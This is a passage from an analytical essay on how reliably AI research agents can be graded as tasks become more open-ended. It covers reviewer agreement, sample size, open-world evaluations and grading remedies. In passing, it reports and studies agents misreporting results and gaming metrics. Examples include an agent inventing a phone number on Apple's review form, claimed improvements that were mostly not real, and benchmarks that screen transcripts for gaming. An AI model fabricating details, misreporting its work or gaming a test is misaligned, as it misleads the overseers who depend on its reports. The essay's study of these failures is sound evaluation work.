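"Random decisions" here means random decisions made at the committees' actual acceptance rates. The 2021 figures count as agreement 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers. The committees rejected most papers, so they often agreed by rejecting the same weak ones. But among the papers that one committee accepted, the other accepted only about half.

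Cortes and Lawrence divided the variance in the 2014 review scores into three parts: 1.28 from the quality that reviewers agreed on, 0.24 from each reviewer's general generosity or harshness, and 1.27 from the individual reviewer's opinion of the particular paper. Organisers can correct for generosity by comparing the scores a reviewer gives to different papers. About half of the remaining variance (1.27 out of 2.55) was subjective.

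By the Spearman-Brown formula, three such reviewers should have a reliability of 0.75. The correlation between two committees directly estimates the same quantity, and in 2014 it was only 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. By the same formula, a correlation of 0.55 corresponds to an effective reliability of about 0.29 per reviewer, and a committee would need about eight such reviewers to reach 0.75.

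One likely reason is that reviewers on the same committee read one another's reviews and discuss the paper. They may move towards a shared opinion that another committee wouldn't have reached, and the calculation then counts their agreement as evidence of the paper's quality. In 2021 the correlation between committees rose only from 0.575 to 0.586 during the discussion period, so the discussions did little to bring the two committees closer together.

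*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimated disagreement between committees from ordinary review data, without duplicate committees. It used 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025. Paper quality accounted for 38% to 58% of the variance in scores, depending on the year. With four reviewers, the usual number at NeurIPS in 2021, the model estimated disagreement at 21.9%, below the 26.6% observed. Estimates of reliability based on a single committee therefore tend to be too high, and most evaluations of AI research have only one set of graders.

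Many of the disagreements concerned borderline papers. When Beygelzimer and colleagues stopped counting near misses as disagreements, such as a marginal acceptance by one committee and a rejection by the other, the disagreement rate fell from 23.0% to 16.0%. They also showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews and asked them to explain the difference. In 48% of the responses, the member said the paper could have gone either way. In 45%, the member stood by the original decision, and in 7%, the member thought the other committee was right. The two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions on 24 papers.

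The committees were even less consistent about which papers were outstanding. One chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, and only three papers were on both lists. Cortes and Lawrence found a related pattern in citations seven years later. Among rejected papers, higher scores went with somewhat more citations (a correlation of 0.22), but among accepted papers the correlation was 0.05, which was not significant. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but both results suggest that reviewers are better at recognising weak research than at identifying the best.

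A paper rejected by one NeurIPS 2021 committee had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other, and the chance was presumably lower for papers with very poor scores. Both AI-written papers in the shadow evaluations got very low scores, so different experts would probably have rejected them too. If future agents write papers near the acceptance threshold, a single grader's decision will be much less informative.

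Graders can also agree for bad reasons. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would be perfectly consistent if both accepted papers based on their number of references.

### Agreement beyond chance

When graders give verdicts such as pass or fail, the percentage on which they agree can be misleading. Two graders who each fail 95% of submissions at random will agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

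κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance from how often each grader gives each verdict. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

In the sample from *Into the Unknown* that Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both passed five submissions on integrity and both failed 17. Opus 5.5 passed seven that Astra failed, and failed one that Astra passed. They agreed on 22 of 30, or 73%. Astra passed 20% of the submissions and Opus 5.5 passed 40%, so by chance they would both pass 8% and both fail 48%, agreeing on 56%. Kappa is (0.73 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.39. The same calculation gives 0.33 for the NeurIPS committees in 2014, 0.35 for those in 2021, and only 0.08 for the special presentations in 2021.

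On individual rubric questions, the two judges agreed 82% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. Each was much more consistent with itself. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues had both judges grade 52 submissions four times, and each judge gave the same answer all four times on roughly nine in ten questions. A judge's consistency with itself is therefore weak evidence that another model would agree with it.

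Small inconsistencies on single questions can also cause large ones in the final grade, because each gate requires a perfect score. Opus 5.5 was slightly more consistent than Astra on single questions, but its overall grade was the same in all four gradings for only 57.7% of submissions, compared with 86.5% for Astra. Astra's changed answers were apparently more often on submissions that had already failed other questions, so they didn't affect the grade. Lee and colleagues chose Astra as the official judge because its overall grades were more consistent.

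#### Agreement about failures

The judge's access to files also affects agreement. Fei and colleagues studied this with AutoResearchEval, their August 2026 benchmark of 70 open-ended tasks and 30 tasks with targets. Eight agents attempted every task once, producing 800 runs. The team then identified 45 patterns of failure, such as reporting a result that the agent's own code does not produce.

Three experts labelled 50 of the runs independently, compared their labels, and clarified, merged or added categories where they disagreed. After five rounds, their kappa was 0.85. This is high, but new experts might agree less on runs that weren't used to refine the categories.

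The team tested two automated judges against the experts' labels on the same 50 runs. One was a single call to a language model given only the transcript. The other was an agent that could inspect the code, logs, data and report, and had to support each finding with specific evidence.

| Measure | Single call | Judge with all files |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that matched the experts' | 84.6% | 92.1% |
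| Share of the experts' failures that it found | 63.5% | 80.7% |
| Kappa for individual failure patterns | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Kappa for broad causes of failure | 0.62 | 0.83 |

The kappas are much lower than the percentages because most patterns are absent from most runs, so a judge would match about two-thirds of the labels by chance. The judge with all the files was clearly better, though part of its advantage may come from its detailed rubric and an automatic check that made it redo weak analyses.

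These figures measure agreement about what went wrong in a run. A careful judge can check whether the report matches the code, but usually can't look up how much a finding is worth. Even for failures, Fei and colleagues are less confident in the labels for patterns that concern the depth of an agent's thinking. Two judges could agree on every failure and still disagree about whether the run's main result was interesting. A kappa of 0.75 is therefore good evidence that automated judges can help diagnose failures, but almost no evidence that they can replace experts in judging the value of research.

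### What a small sample can show

Better grading does nothing about a shortage of tasks. Suppose that an agent has a probability p of writing an acceptable paper and that its attempts are independent. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p at which this would still happen at least 5% of the time is

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The two rejections in the shadow evaluations are compatible with an acceptance rate of up to 78% at 95% confidence. An agent whose papers are accepted three times out of four would have two in a row rejected about 6% of the time. Each agent in *Into the Unknown* had zero valid submissions in 15, which is compatible with a rate of up to 18%. These are one-sided upper limits. The upper ends of two-sided 95% intervals are 84% and 22%.

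The 78% figure is an upper limit, and the agent's true acceptance rate is probably lower, because the reviews from the shadow evaluations describe serious flaws and the scores were far below the threshold. The calculation uses only the fact that both papers failed. It also assumes that the questions are a random sample, but Kirgis and colleagues needed unpublished papers whose authors were willing to take part.

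To bring the limit below 5%, evaluators would need 59 runs without a success. At the shadow evaluations' budget of $3,000 per run, that would cost up to $177,000 in model usage, plus GPUs and several days of an expert's time for each paper. Scores with more than two possible values give more information from a small sample. For instance, the share of rubric questions passed distinguished the agents in *Into the Unknown* even though none of them produced a valid submission.

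Small samples also make rankings uncertain. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity gate on 11 of 15 problems (95% confidence interval for the pass rate: 45% to 92%), and GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 6 (16% to 68%). Astra is probably better, but the intervals overlap substantially. Both agents faced the same 15 problems, so comparing their results problem by problem could be more precise.

#### Why 135 submissions are not 135 trials

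The 135 submissions in *Into the Unknown*, 15 from each of nine agents, share problems, agents and a judge. They therefore provide less evidence than 135 independent trials, in which zero successes would put the upper limit at 2.2%. If one scientist's conditions are impossible to meet, all nine agents will fail that problem, and the nine failures will provide little more evidence than one would. If an agent habitually misreports its experiments, it may fail all 15 problems for the same reason.

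A standard correction gives the effective number of independent trials when nine agents attempt each problem:

135 / (1 + 8ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between two agents' results on the same problem. With no correlation the answer is 135, and with perfect correlation it is 15. Every submission failed, so the final verdicts can't reveal ρ, but the share of integrity questions passed gives some indication. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that the agent's identity and the length of the run explained 61% of the variance in these shares. Adding the identity of the problem raised this to 77%. That corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.3 after allowing for differences between agents. If the final verdicts were equally correlated, the 135 submissions would be worth about 40 independent trials, and the upper limit would be about 7%.

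This correction accounts only for the shared problems. The 7% limit would describe the average of nine agents, several of them much weaker than the best. For GPT-6 Astra alone, there are 15 attempts and the upper limit is 18%. The same model judged every submission, and Claude Opus 5 drafted all the rubrics, so a systematic mistake by either could affect all 135 results, and collecting more submissions the same way wouldn't remove it.

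The 800 runs in AutoResearchEval are likewise eight attempts at each of 100 tasks. A sound way to calculate uncertainty from such data is to resample whole tasks, keeping every agent's result on a task together. Lee and colleagues did this when they tested whether longer runs produced better papers, so their confidence intervals reflect 15 problems instead of 135 submissions.

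## What more open tasks add in realism

Scores are least reliable for agents' answers to open questions and for their self-directed research, so evaluators need a good reason to set such tasks. The main reason is realism, meaning how closely a task's demands match those of the research it represents. AI companies tune training scripts to lower a known loss, and a fixed-metric task reproduces that work well, but it is much less like research into why a training method works.

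### What each step up adds

Fixed-goal tasks also require the agent to work out which changes produced a gain. In a fixed-metric task, an agent can submit ten changes together without knowing which of them helped. A company that wants to use the result in a much larger model needs to know, because each change takes effort to carry over and some gains, such as those from better tuning, may not appear in the larger model.

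An open question also requires the agent to choose which evidence to rely on. *ZGCM-1* compared six designs for its model's attention, the mechanism that relates each piece of a text to earlier pieces, by training each on 10 billion tokens (short pieces of text). The team chose the fastest design, which had a final loss of 1.93, over a similar but slower one that reached 1.92. An evaluator who fixes the metric decides in advance whether loss or speed counts. The team also had to judge whether runs on 10 billion tokens were good evidence about a model that would train on more than 4 trillion.

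A self-directed task also requires the AI to choose which question is worth asking. Before those runs, somebody had to decide to use the computing time to study attention rather than, say, the choice of training text. Even self-directed evaluations test only part of this ability. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* divides high-level decisions into setting a direction and authorising steps with severe or hard-to-reverse effects, such as a costly training run or the release of a model. An agent with its own fixed budget never has to decide whether its project or another team's should get the chips.

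### Open-world evaluations

Realism also depends on the environment an agent works in. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks can both overstate and understate what agents can do outside them.

Benchmarks can overstate ability because developers can train for any task that evaluators specify precisely enough to score. Some evaluation platforms also run reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. A model may therefore have practised tasks much like those in the test, even if it never saw the test itself. Fixed-metric research tasks seem especially easy to practise for, since a developer can turn almost any training script into a practice task. Benchmarks also leave out much of the vagueness and disorder of real assignments.

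Benchmarks with hundreds of tasks can understate ability because an agent may fail for an incidental reason at work it could otherwise do, such as when a website requires proof that the user is human or limits the number of requests. The evaluator can't step in each time or spend much on any one task. By contrast, an experiment in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler cost about $20,000.

Kapoor and colleagues recommend open-world evaluations as a complement to benchmarks and classify evaluations by five criteria. No single criterion determines the classification, and many evaluations fall between the two categories.

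| Criterion | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | A sealed test environment | Live users, services or platforms |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human effort | Days or weeks, with many interdependent steps |
| Number of tasks | A large suite | One or a few, which people can inspect closely |
| Human intervention | Only to set up the environment | Allowed when an obstacle is incidental to the ability under test |
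| Method of evaluation | One aggregate metric over many runs | Mainly a detailed analysis of the agent's logs |

In their first experiment, an agent had to develop a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. It also invented a phone number for Apple's review form. The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that was for development. Nearly all the rest went to repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. A coding benchmark would have covered only the development.

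None of the five criteria concerns who chooses the question. The app experiment had a fixed goal, and the examples that Kapoor and colleagues survey include agents that train small language models or post-train other AI systems. Evaluators often score such work with a fixed metric. An evaluation can therefore have very realistic surroundings and still leave the agent few research decisions. An agent could also investigate an open question inside a sealed environment. The shadow evaluations combined an open question with fairly realistic surroundings, so their results can't show which caused more trouble.

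Open-world evaluations are mainly meant to find the upper limit of what agents can do, which gives policymakers early warning of abilities that may soon be common. A single success is enough for that, but it is weak evidence of what a typical attempt would produce. One success in one attempt is compatible with a success rate as low as 5%, at 95% confidence. The rule about interventions is also harder to apply to research than to app development. A person who solves a CAPTCHA for the agent does not diminish its achievement, but a person who tells the agent that its approach will not work supplies some of the judgment that a research evaluation is supposed to test.

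### The make-up of real AI research

Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) describes early work on evaluations as piecemeal, with tasks chosen because they seemed intuitively relevant rather than by studying how researchers spend their time. Epoch AI later proposed breaking an AI researcher's job into fine-grained tasks, partly to help people interpret benchmark results. Its taxonomy has six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running training and evaluations, analysing the results and communicating them. These phases describe activities rather than degrees of open-endedness, so they give only indirect evidence of how much research is open-ended.

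*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) used the taxonomy to sort the output of OpenAI's coding agents. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. By August, technical help and the monitoring of training runs had also grown notably, while high-level planning remained a minimal share. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. But OpenAI measured these shares by the amount of text the agents produced, which probably understates the importance of planning, because a decision to drop a project may take only one sentence while the project's code takes thousands of lines.

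OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimated how often agents finish the tasks that researchers delegate to them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose between March and October. It went from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

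OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If researchers learn that agents fail at vague assignments, they may stop delegating them, and the success rate will then rise even if the agents haven't changed. In its September analysis, OpenAI also excluded tasks whose outcome its classifier could not determine, and these probably included many of the more open ones. The figures are therefore better evidence about work that researchers consider suitable for agents than about research as a whole.

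Openness doesn't explain all the differences within that work either. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. Such code usually has clear tests of whether it works, so the low figure probably reflects technical difficulty.

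Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* instead measures how much of the company's research AI performs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and organised them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated each kind from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the resulting index weights tasks by human working time.

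*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, while people make the decisions and fit the parts together. The 26% that Claude "leads" is at AL4, where it completes most of a task from a broad prompt. Nothing reached AL5, so at least 64% of the work was at AL3, which means a person still directed Claude closely in most of its work. The levels don't show how open the 26% at AL4 was.

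The *ZGCM-1* contributors likewise gave AI more autonomy in experimentation and deployment than in the design of architectures and learning algorithms. All three sources suggest that most labour in AI research goes into work with a predetermined aim. If so, fixed-metric and fixed-goal tasks realistically represent most of a researcher's work. But none of the three measures how much each kind of work contributes to progress. A single early decision about direction could determine whether anything the agents build later is useful.

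### Which degree matters most

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who all took part in the shadow evaluations, see a widening gap between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended work (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, November 2026). In the paper on those evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues point out that many forecasts of AI speeding up its own development assume that researchers will hand whole projects to agents. An agent that is good only at improving a given metric can't take over a whole project, so on this view, rising scores on fixed-metric tasks are a poor guide to how soon AI will automate research.

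OpenAI's interviews with its researchers partly support this. The Rundown AI reports that interviewees criticised the agents' research judgment and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that came up in the interviews.

The opposing view is that optimising well-specified objectives may drive much of AI progress, in which case fixed-metric tasks are realistic for the part of research that matters most. *ZGCM-1* provides a good example. The team estimates that its model reached a given loss about 4.2 times as fast as a comparable baseline would have, by multiplying four separate gains:

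1.4 × 1.5 × 1.8 × 1.1 ≈ 4.2.

The first factor comes from faster attention, the second from less precise arithmetic, the third from a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model's weights), and the last from the arrangement of the model's layers. The estimate is rough. An evaluator could have chosen in advance how to measure each of these gains. The team took several of the components, including the optimizer, from other researchers' published work. An agent that combined them equally well would have done very useful work, but it would not have shown that it could invent a new component.

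METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides stronger evidence for the opposing view. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. If this means 80% of the increase over the historical rate, the rate without AI assistance would have been about 1.2 times the historical rate (1 + 0.2 × 0.9). Agents that rarely choose their own questions may therefore already be speeding up AI development a lot.

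The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also measured progress mostly on tasks with clear answers. If AI-assisted research improves models mainly at such tasks, this measure will capture the improvement but miss the lack of progress elsewhere.

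*Does AI speed up research?* argues that the returns from this kind of optimisation diminish sharply because agents find only the easy improvements. It estimates that in March 2026, an agent could improve leading algorithms by about as much as a week of professional work would, but that running it twice would not produce two weeks' worth. Agents have since kept improving results for longer, including more than eight days on the NanoGPT speedrun, so the one-week figure is probably out of date. But no agent found a fundamentally new method in the speedrun either, which is consistent with the paper's argument.

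Part of the disagreement is about quantities. Amdahl's law, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites, describes how the slow parts of a process limit the benefit of speeding up the rest. If a share s of the work becomes k times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

If choosing questions and evidence takes 10% of researchers' time, and agents do the other 90% ten times as fast, research as a whole becomes 5.3 times as fast. That would be a large change even if agents never learned to choose a question. But people's choices would then take up 53% of the time, and no further improvement in the agents' work could make research more than ten times as fast as it was originally. OpenAI's September report likewise predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck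 that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The formula assumes that the two kinds of work don't affect each other, which is probably the weakest point in any such calculation. Faster experiments would achieve little if the questions were poor. But if each experiment takes few enough resources, a team can try most of its ideas and has less need to choose well among them. People may also not be the only ones choosing ideas for long. OpenAI's interviewees said that Codex had helped to generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last.

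### Why existing scores don't isolate openness

Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86 of 100 problems in REE, but produced no valid submission for the 15 research directions in *Into the Unknown*. This gap can't be attributed to openness alone, because the fields, time limits and pass marks also differed. A small improvement on expert code counts as a success in REE, while one misreported figure is enough to fail an otherwise solid paper in *Into the Unknown*.

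The shadow evaluations also differed in using an older model, a six-day limit and the standards of a leading conference. Any of these differences could produce a large gap in scores between two equally open tasks, so the gap between the published scores can't be used to estimate how much openness lowers scores. Testing the same agents on a single benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of openness either if the kind of research differs, which is why Fei and colleagues declined to compare their tasks that had targets with those that didn't.

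The version of TasteVal without validation data comes closest to a controlled test because it kept the problems the same. But it covered only four tasks, and the evaluators still chose the problems.

### A matched experiment

A better experiment would vary only the degree of open-endedness. Evaluators could write four assignments on one subject, such as how to train small language models when text is scarce.

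| Degree | Assignment |
|---|---|
| Fixed-metric task | Reach the lowest validation loss you can with these 100 million words of training text. |
| Fixed-goal task | Devise a method that gains more than the baseline from repeated passes through this text, and show that the method causes the gain. |
| Open-question task | When do repeated passes through the same text stop helping, and why? |
| Self-directed task | Find out something worth knowing about training on scarce text. |

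The same agents would attempt all four tasks, with the same scaffold, starting code, data, internet access and budget. Each attempt would start without memory of the others and would have to produce a report, the code and the full logs. Otherwise, graders might get only a program from the fixed-metric task and a long argument from the open question, and the difference in format could affect their verdicts.

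A validation loss and a grade for an argument have no common scale, and graders may also be harsher on open work. Comparing agents with people at each degree of open-endedness would deal with both problems. Human researchers would receive the same assignments and budget as the agents, and each person would do only one assignment so that nobody could reuse what they had learned. An editor would put the reports into a uniform style to make it harder to guess which ones the agents wrote. Experts would then compare an agent's report with a person's report on the same assignment and choose the better piece of research.

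If w_d is the share of pairs that agents win at degree d, the effect of one step up is

w_(d+1) − w_d.

Suppose agents win 80% of the pairs on the fixed-metric task, 70% on the fixed goal, 40% on the open question and 35% on the self-directed task. The largest drop, 30 percentage points, comes when the agent has to choose the evidence. The share falls only five more points when it also has to choose the question. Harsh grading would not change these shares if it applied equally to people and agents, and the comparison needs no pass mark. On the fixed-metric task, the evaluators could check the experts' choices against the measured losses. If the experts often preferred the report with the worse loss, they would be rewarding something other than success at the assignment.

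At the usual standards (5% significance and 80% power), detecting a fall from 80% to 40% takes about 20 independent pairs per degree, and detecting a fall from 80% to 60% takes about 80. Twenty pairs per degree would require 80 agent runs and 80 human attempts. With the shadow evaluations' limit of $3,000 per run, the agents' model usage could cost up to $240,000. Shorter runs would be cheaper but might favour agents, which beat experts at two hours in RE-Bench and lost to them at 32 hours. A careful study would therefore test at least two time limits. It would also repeat the comparison in other subjects.

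In the self-directed task, agents and people would still study different questions, and it is easier to write a convincing report on an easy question. The evaluators could give both the questions that agents chose and the questions that people chose to a new group of agents and people. If agents did as well as people on the same questions but worse when each group chose its own, the weakness would be in their choice of question. The same exchange could separate the choice of evidence from the ability to carry out a plan.

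A steep fall in the agents' share would show that openness itself is hard for them. Evaluators would have to repeat the experiment with newer models to learn whether the gap was widening, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan believe.

Even then, the result wouldn't show how much AI progress depends on open work. To test that, the evaluators could apply the findings from each degree of open-endedness to the training of a larger model and measure how much computing time each set saves. If the findings from the fixed-metric task saved the most, that would considerably support the opposing view. But the test would favour immediately usable results. An explanation of why repeating training text stops helping might save no computing time until another researcher turned it into a method.

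## Whether openness must make scores less reliable

Evaluators who want the realism of open tasks currently have to accept less reliable scores. This may only reflect how people grade open work today, or it may be unavoidable. The argument that it is unavoidable has three premises:

1. A score repeats only if different graders apply the same standard.
2. Graders apply the same standard only if somebody fixed it before the work began.
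3. Whatever the evaluator fixes before the work begins is a decision that the agent doesn't get to make.

The argument concludes that every decision an evaluator hands to the agent makes scores less reliable.

That conclusion is too strong, because the premises imply at most that the evaluator has to keep some decisions, not all of them. In a fixed-metric task, the agent can choose any method within the rules, and a verifier scores the result as consistently as if the evaluator had prescribed the method. Kirgis and colleagues say automatic verification makes evaluations objective, repeatable and cheap to scale, but restricts them to tasks where metrics chosen in advance can define success. Leaving a decision to the agent therefore makes scores less reliable only if the grader has to judge that decision.

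Scores can also be reliable without a common standard, but this requires many graders. Ten graders with different standards can still produce a stable average, just as an opinion poll gives similar results when repeated even though the people in it disagree.

### Agreement without a standard fixed in advance

Experts don't always need a grading standard written for the task. The authors who graded the shadow evaluations had only a general conference review form. Other experts would probably have rejected the same papers, but nobody has tested this.

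A simple model shows why experts should agree about very weak work. Suppose that each grader sees a paper's true quality plus a random error, and passes the paper if the total is above a pass mark. If p is the chance that one grader passes it, two independent graders agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

The table assumes normally distributed errors and measures the paper's distance from the pass mark in standard deviations of those errors.

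| Distance below the pass mark | Chance that one grader passes it | Chance that two graders agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 57% |
| 1 | 16% | 73% |
| 2 | 2% | 96% |

The agreement figures are the same for papers above the mark. An evaluator who tests graders on today's weak papers could therefore find 96% agreement, but agreement among the same graders could fall to 57% when agents improve. The 96% agreement would also help little in comparing agents, because the graders would reject nearly every paper.

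The NeurIPS experiments only partly support the idea that disagreement is concentrated near the pass mark. In 2021, near misses made up less than a third of the disagreements. The model can explain some of the rest, since a borderline paper may get one enthusiastic committee and one hostile one. The committees also barely agreed on which papers were outstanding. That is harder to judge than whether to accept a paper, but the weak agreement suggests that few papers were so good that everyone recognised it.

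### FrontierML's hidden evaluation

An evaluator can fix a standard but keep it secret, which leaves the agent to decide how to measure its own progress. FrontierML, a benchmark that Synthetic Sciences released in November 2026, does this. According to YesPress' *Synthetic Sciences* (2026), the company is a start-up founded in 2025 that develops AI research agents and had two people in July 2026.

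Radar Digital's *FrontierML* describes a benchmark of 25 open problems in machine learning research. One area is pre-training language models without backpropagation, the usual way to calculate how to change each weight. Each agent had 12 hours per problem, with H100 GPUs, tools for generating synthetic data, and collections of papers and datasets. It had no direct access to the criteria for the final score, so it had to develop its own measures of progress and decide how far to trust them. A hidden evaluation then scored the model or method it produced.

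Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest mean score, 0.523 on a normalised scale, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. None of the five models reached the benchmark's high-performance level on any problem. How poor 0.523 is depends on which results Synthetic Sciences placed at 0 and 1. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject, and the agents worked in its virtual laboratory. It has released 15 of the problems with complete records of the agents' work, which outsiders can check, though future models may also train on them.

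FrontierML is a counterexample to the third premise as stated. Its evaluators fixed a standard in advance, and the agents still had to decide how to measure their progress. Similarly, companies often develop a model using their own tests and learn only later, from users, whether it is any good.

But to write a hidden test, the evaluator still has to know what form success will take. Suppose an agent spent its 12 hours finding out why training without backpropagation fails in large models. The explanation might be worth more than a slightly better method, but a test that can only run a submitted method would give it no credit. By the definitions used here, FrontierML's problems seem closest to fixed-goal tasks with one extra decision for the agent.

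Secrecy can also make a score unfair. An agent might reasonably aim for the lowest loss per hour of computing when the hidden test measures loss per word of training text. It would then get the same low score every time, even if its work was good. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee and colleagues told the agent every condition that the graders would apply, so that the difficulty would come from carrying out the research and not from missing information. However, this disclosure also takes away the agent's chance to decide what success should mean.

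Poor science can score well on a hidden test too. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes AGENT4SCI, a benchmark that gives agents a metric to improve and withholds the test data. Its developers acknowledge that an agent can raise the test score with an "ecologically dubious" methodology. They check every transcript for four kinds of gaming and for academic misconduct, but can't rule out subtler problems, such as an agent interpreting the task in whatever way suits it.

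#### Letting an agent write the standard

Someone has to set the standard, but that can be an AI agent. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a person states in one sentence what a benchmark should test, and a research agent builds it, including the instructions, reference solutions and grading criteria. It does this before other agents attempt the tasks, and a judge then grades those agents' answers against the criteria.

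A low score then has several possible explanations. The task may be hard, broken or impossible, the grading criteria may be wrong, or the research agent may have made up the material behind the task. An LLM judge therefore has to review the benchmark for construct validity, correctness, feasibility and usefulness. Graders often disagree about usefulness, so this arrangement still depends on an unreliable judgment, but about the benchmark rather than the answers.

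### Necessary conditions and process grading

To write a hidden test, an evaluator must know what a successful result looks like. The scientists who contributed to *Into the Unknown* needed to know less, because they stated only what any acceptable paper would have to contain. Lee and colleagues describe this as asking whether a paper is honest, complete and up to a standard the scientist set, instead of whether it is good science.

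If a condition really is necessary, a paper that fails it can't be acceptable, but a paper that meets it may still not be good. Suppose two papers on noise in a quantum algorithm meet every condition, but one explains why the algorithm fails while the other only reports the noise level at which it does. Both would get the same grade. The evaluator could add a condition that asks for an explanation, but each such condition describes more of the expected answer and leaves the agent less to decide.

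The share of conditions met can only roughly rank papers that fail, because conditions in the same gate count equally however serious they are. A condition may also turn out to be unnecessary. For example, an agent might show that the scientist's proposed direction rests on a mistake, and a consistent grader would then reject a valuable paper every time.

Process grading requires even less of the evaluator. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) uses neither a reference answer nor a rubric written for the task. It examines how an agent's hypotheses, experiments and observed evidence fit together in the record of the run, and tries to measure whether a claim follows from the evidence using counts that a program can compute. It also has to distinguish an agent's statement that it ran an experiment from evidence that the experiment ran. Only 16–29% of the improvements agents claimed were real.

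This is a stronger counterexample to the third premise than FrontierML, because the same criteria apply in any field and the agent makes every research decision. Grading still requires some judgments about meaning, such as whether evidence bears on a claim, and *Open-Endedness Bench* cites earlier work in which even strong language models struggled to find the decisive errors in agents' records.

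Process grading also can't show whether the work mattered, because an agent can investigate a trivial question flawlessly. Asking an LLM to rate the work's innovativeness is a poor way to find out, since *MLRC-Bench* found that such ratings did not match how well agents' methods performed.

| Remedy | What the evaluator fixes | What the agent can still decide | What the score can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
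| Hidden test | The form of the result and a test for it | The method and its own measures of progress | Whether a different kind of result would have been valuable |
| Necessary conditions | The question and minimum requirements | The method and many of the experiments | Which of the passing papers is better |
| Process grading | General rules for sound reasoning from evidence | Everything, including the question | Whether the finding mattered |
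| More graders | Nothing beyond the task itself | Everything that the task leaves open | Whether the graders share a mistake |

### What reliability costs

The trade-off between openness and reliability has a third term, cost, because evaluators can buy reliability with more graders or longer reviews. Rearranging the Spearman-Brown formula gives the number of graders needed for a target reliability R when each has reliability r:

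k = [R / (1 − R)] × [(1 − r) / r].

For a target of 0.8, the first factor is 4. One grader is enough if r is 0.9, four are needed if it is 0.5, and about ten if it is 0.29, the effective figure for a NeurIPS reviewer in 2014. If an expert's review cost $1,500, ten reviews of one paper would cost $15,000, which is five times the model budget for a run in the shadow evaluations. Grading very open tasks could easily cost more than the research.

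The formula also shows when longer reviews are a better use of money than more reviews. Doubling the time for each review saves money only if it more than doubles r / (1 − r). If reliability starts at 0.30, the extra time would have to raise it above about 0.46. That seems plausible if the extra time lets graders inspect the code, but less so if it only lets them reread the paper.

Money can't always buy additional independent graders. A shadow evaluation depends on people who have spent months on the same unpublished question, and most papers have only a few such authors. They have also worked together, so they probably share opinions about which approaches are promising. A large group of outside reviewers would be more independent but would lack the authors' knowledge of the question.

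Necessary conditions save expert time. The 135 submissions to *Into the Unknown* took about 1,943 hours to generate (roughly 14 hours each) and 63 hours to grade (roughly 28 minutes each). The scientists spent most of their effort on the conditions, which can be reused for every agent that attempts the problem. In a shadow evaluation, by contrast, an expert has to read each new paper from the beginning. Evaluators could combine the two methods by sending experts only the papers that an automated judge classifies as honest. This would have cut the number of papers in *Into the Unknown* by 84%, but the judge could wrongly discard good work before an expert saw it.

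Switching to a cheaper grader can also change the kind of evaluation a task provides. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of GDPval, which OpenAI designed for expert reviewers to grade by hand. People commonly report its results through GDPval-AA, which a language model grades. The assignments are equally open in both versions, but the automated version behaves much more like an ordinary benchmark.

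### Which degree suits which purpose

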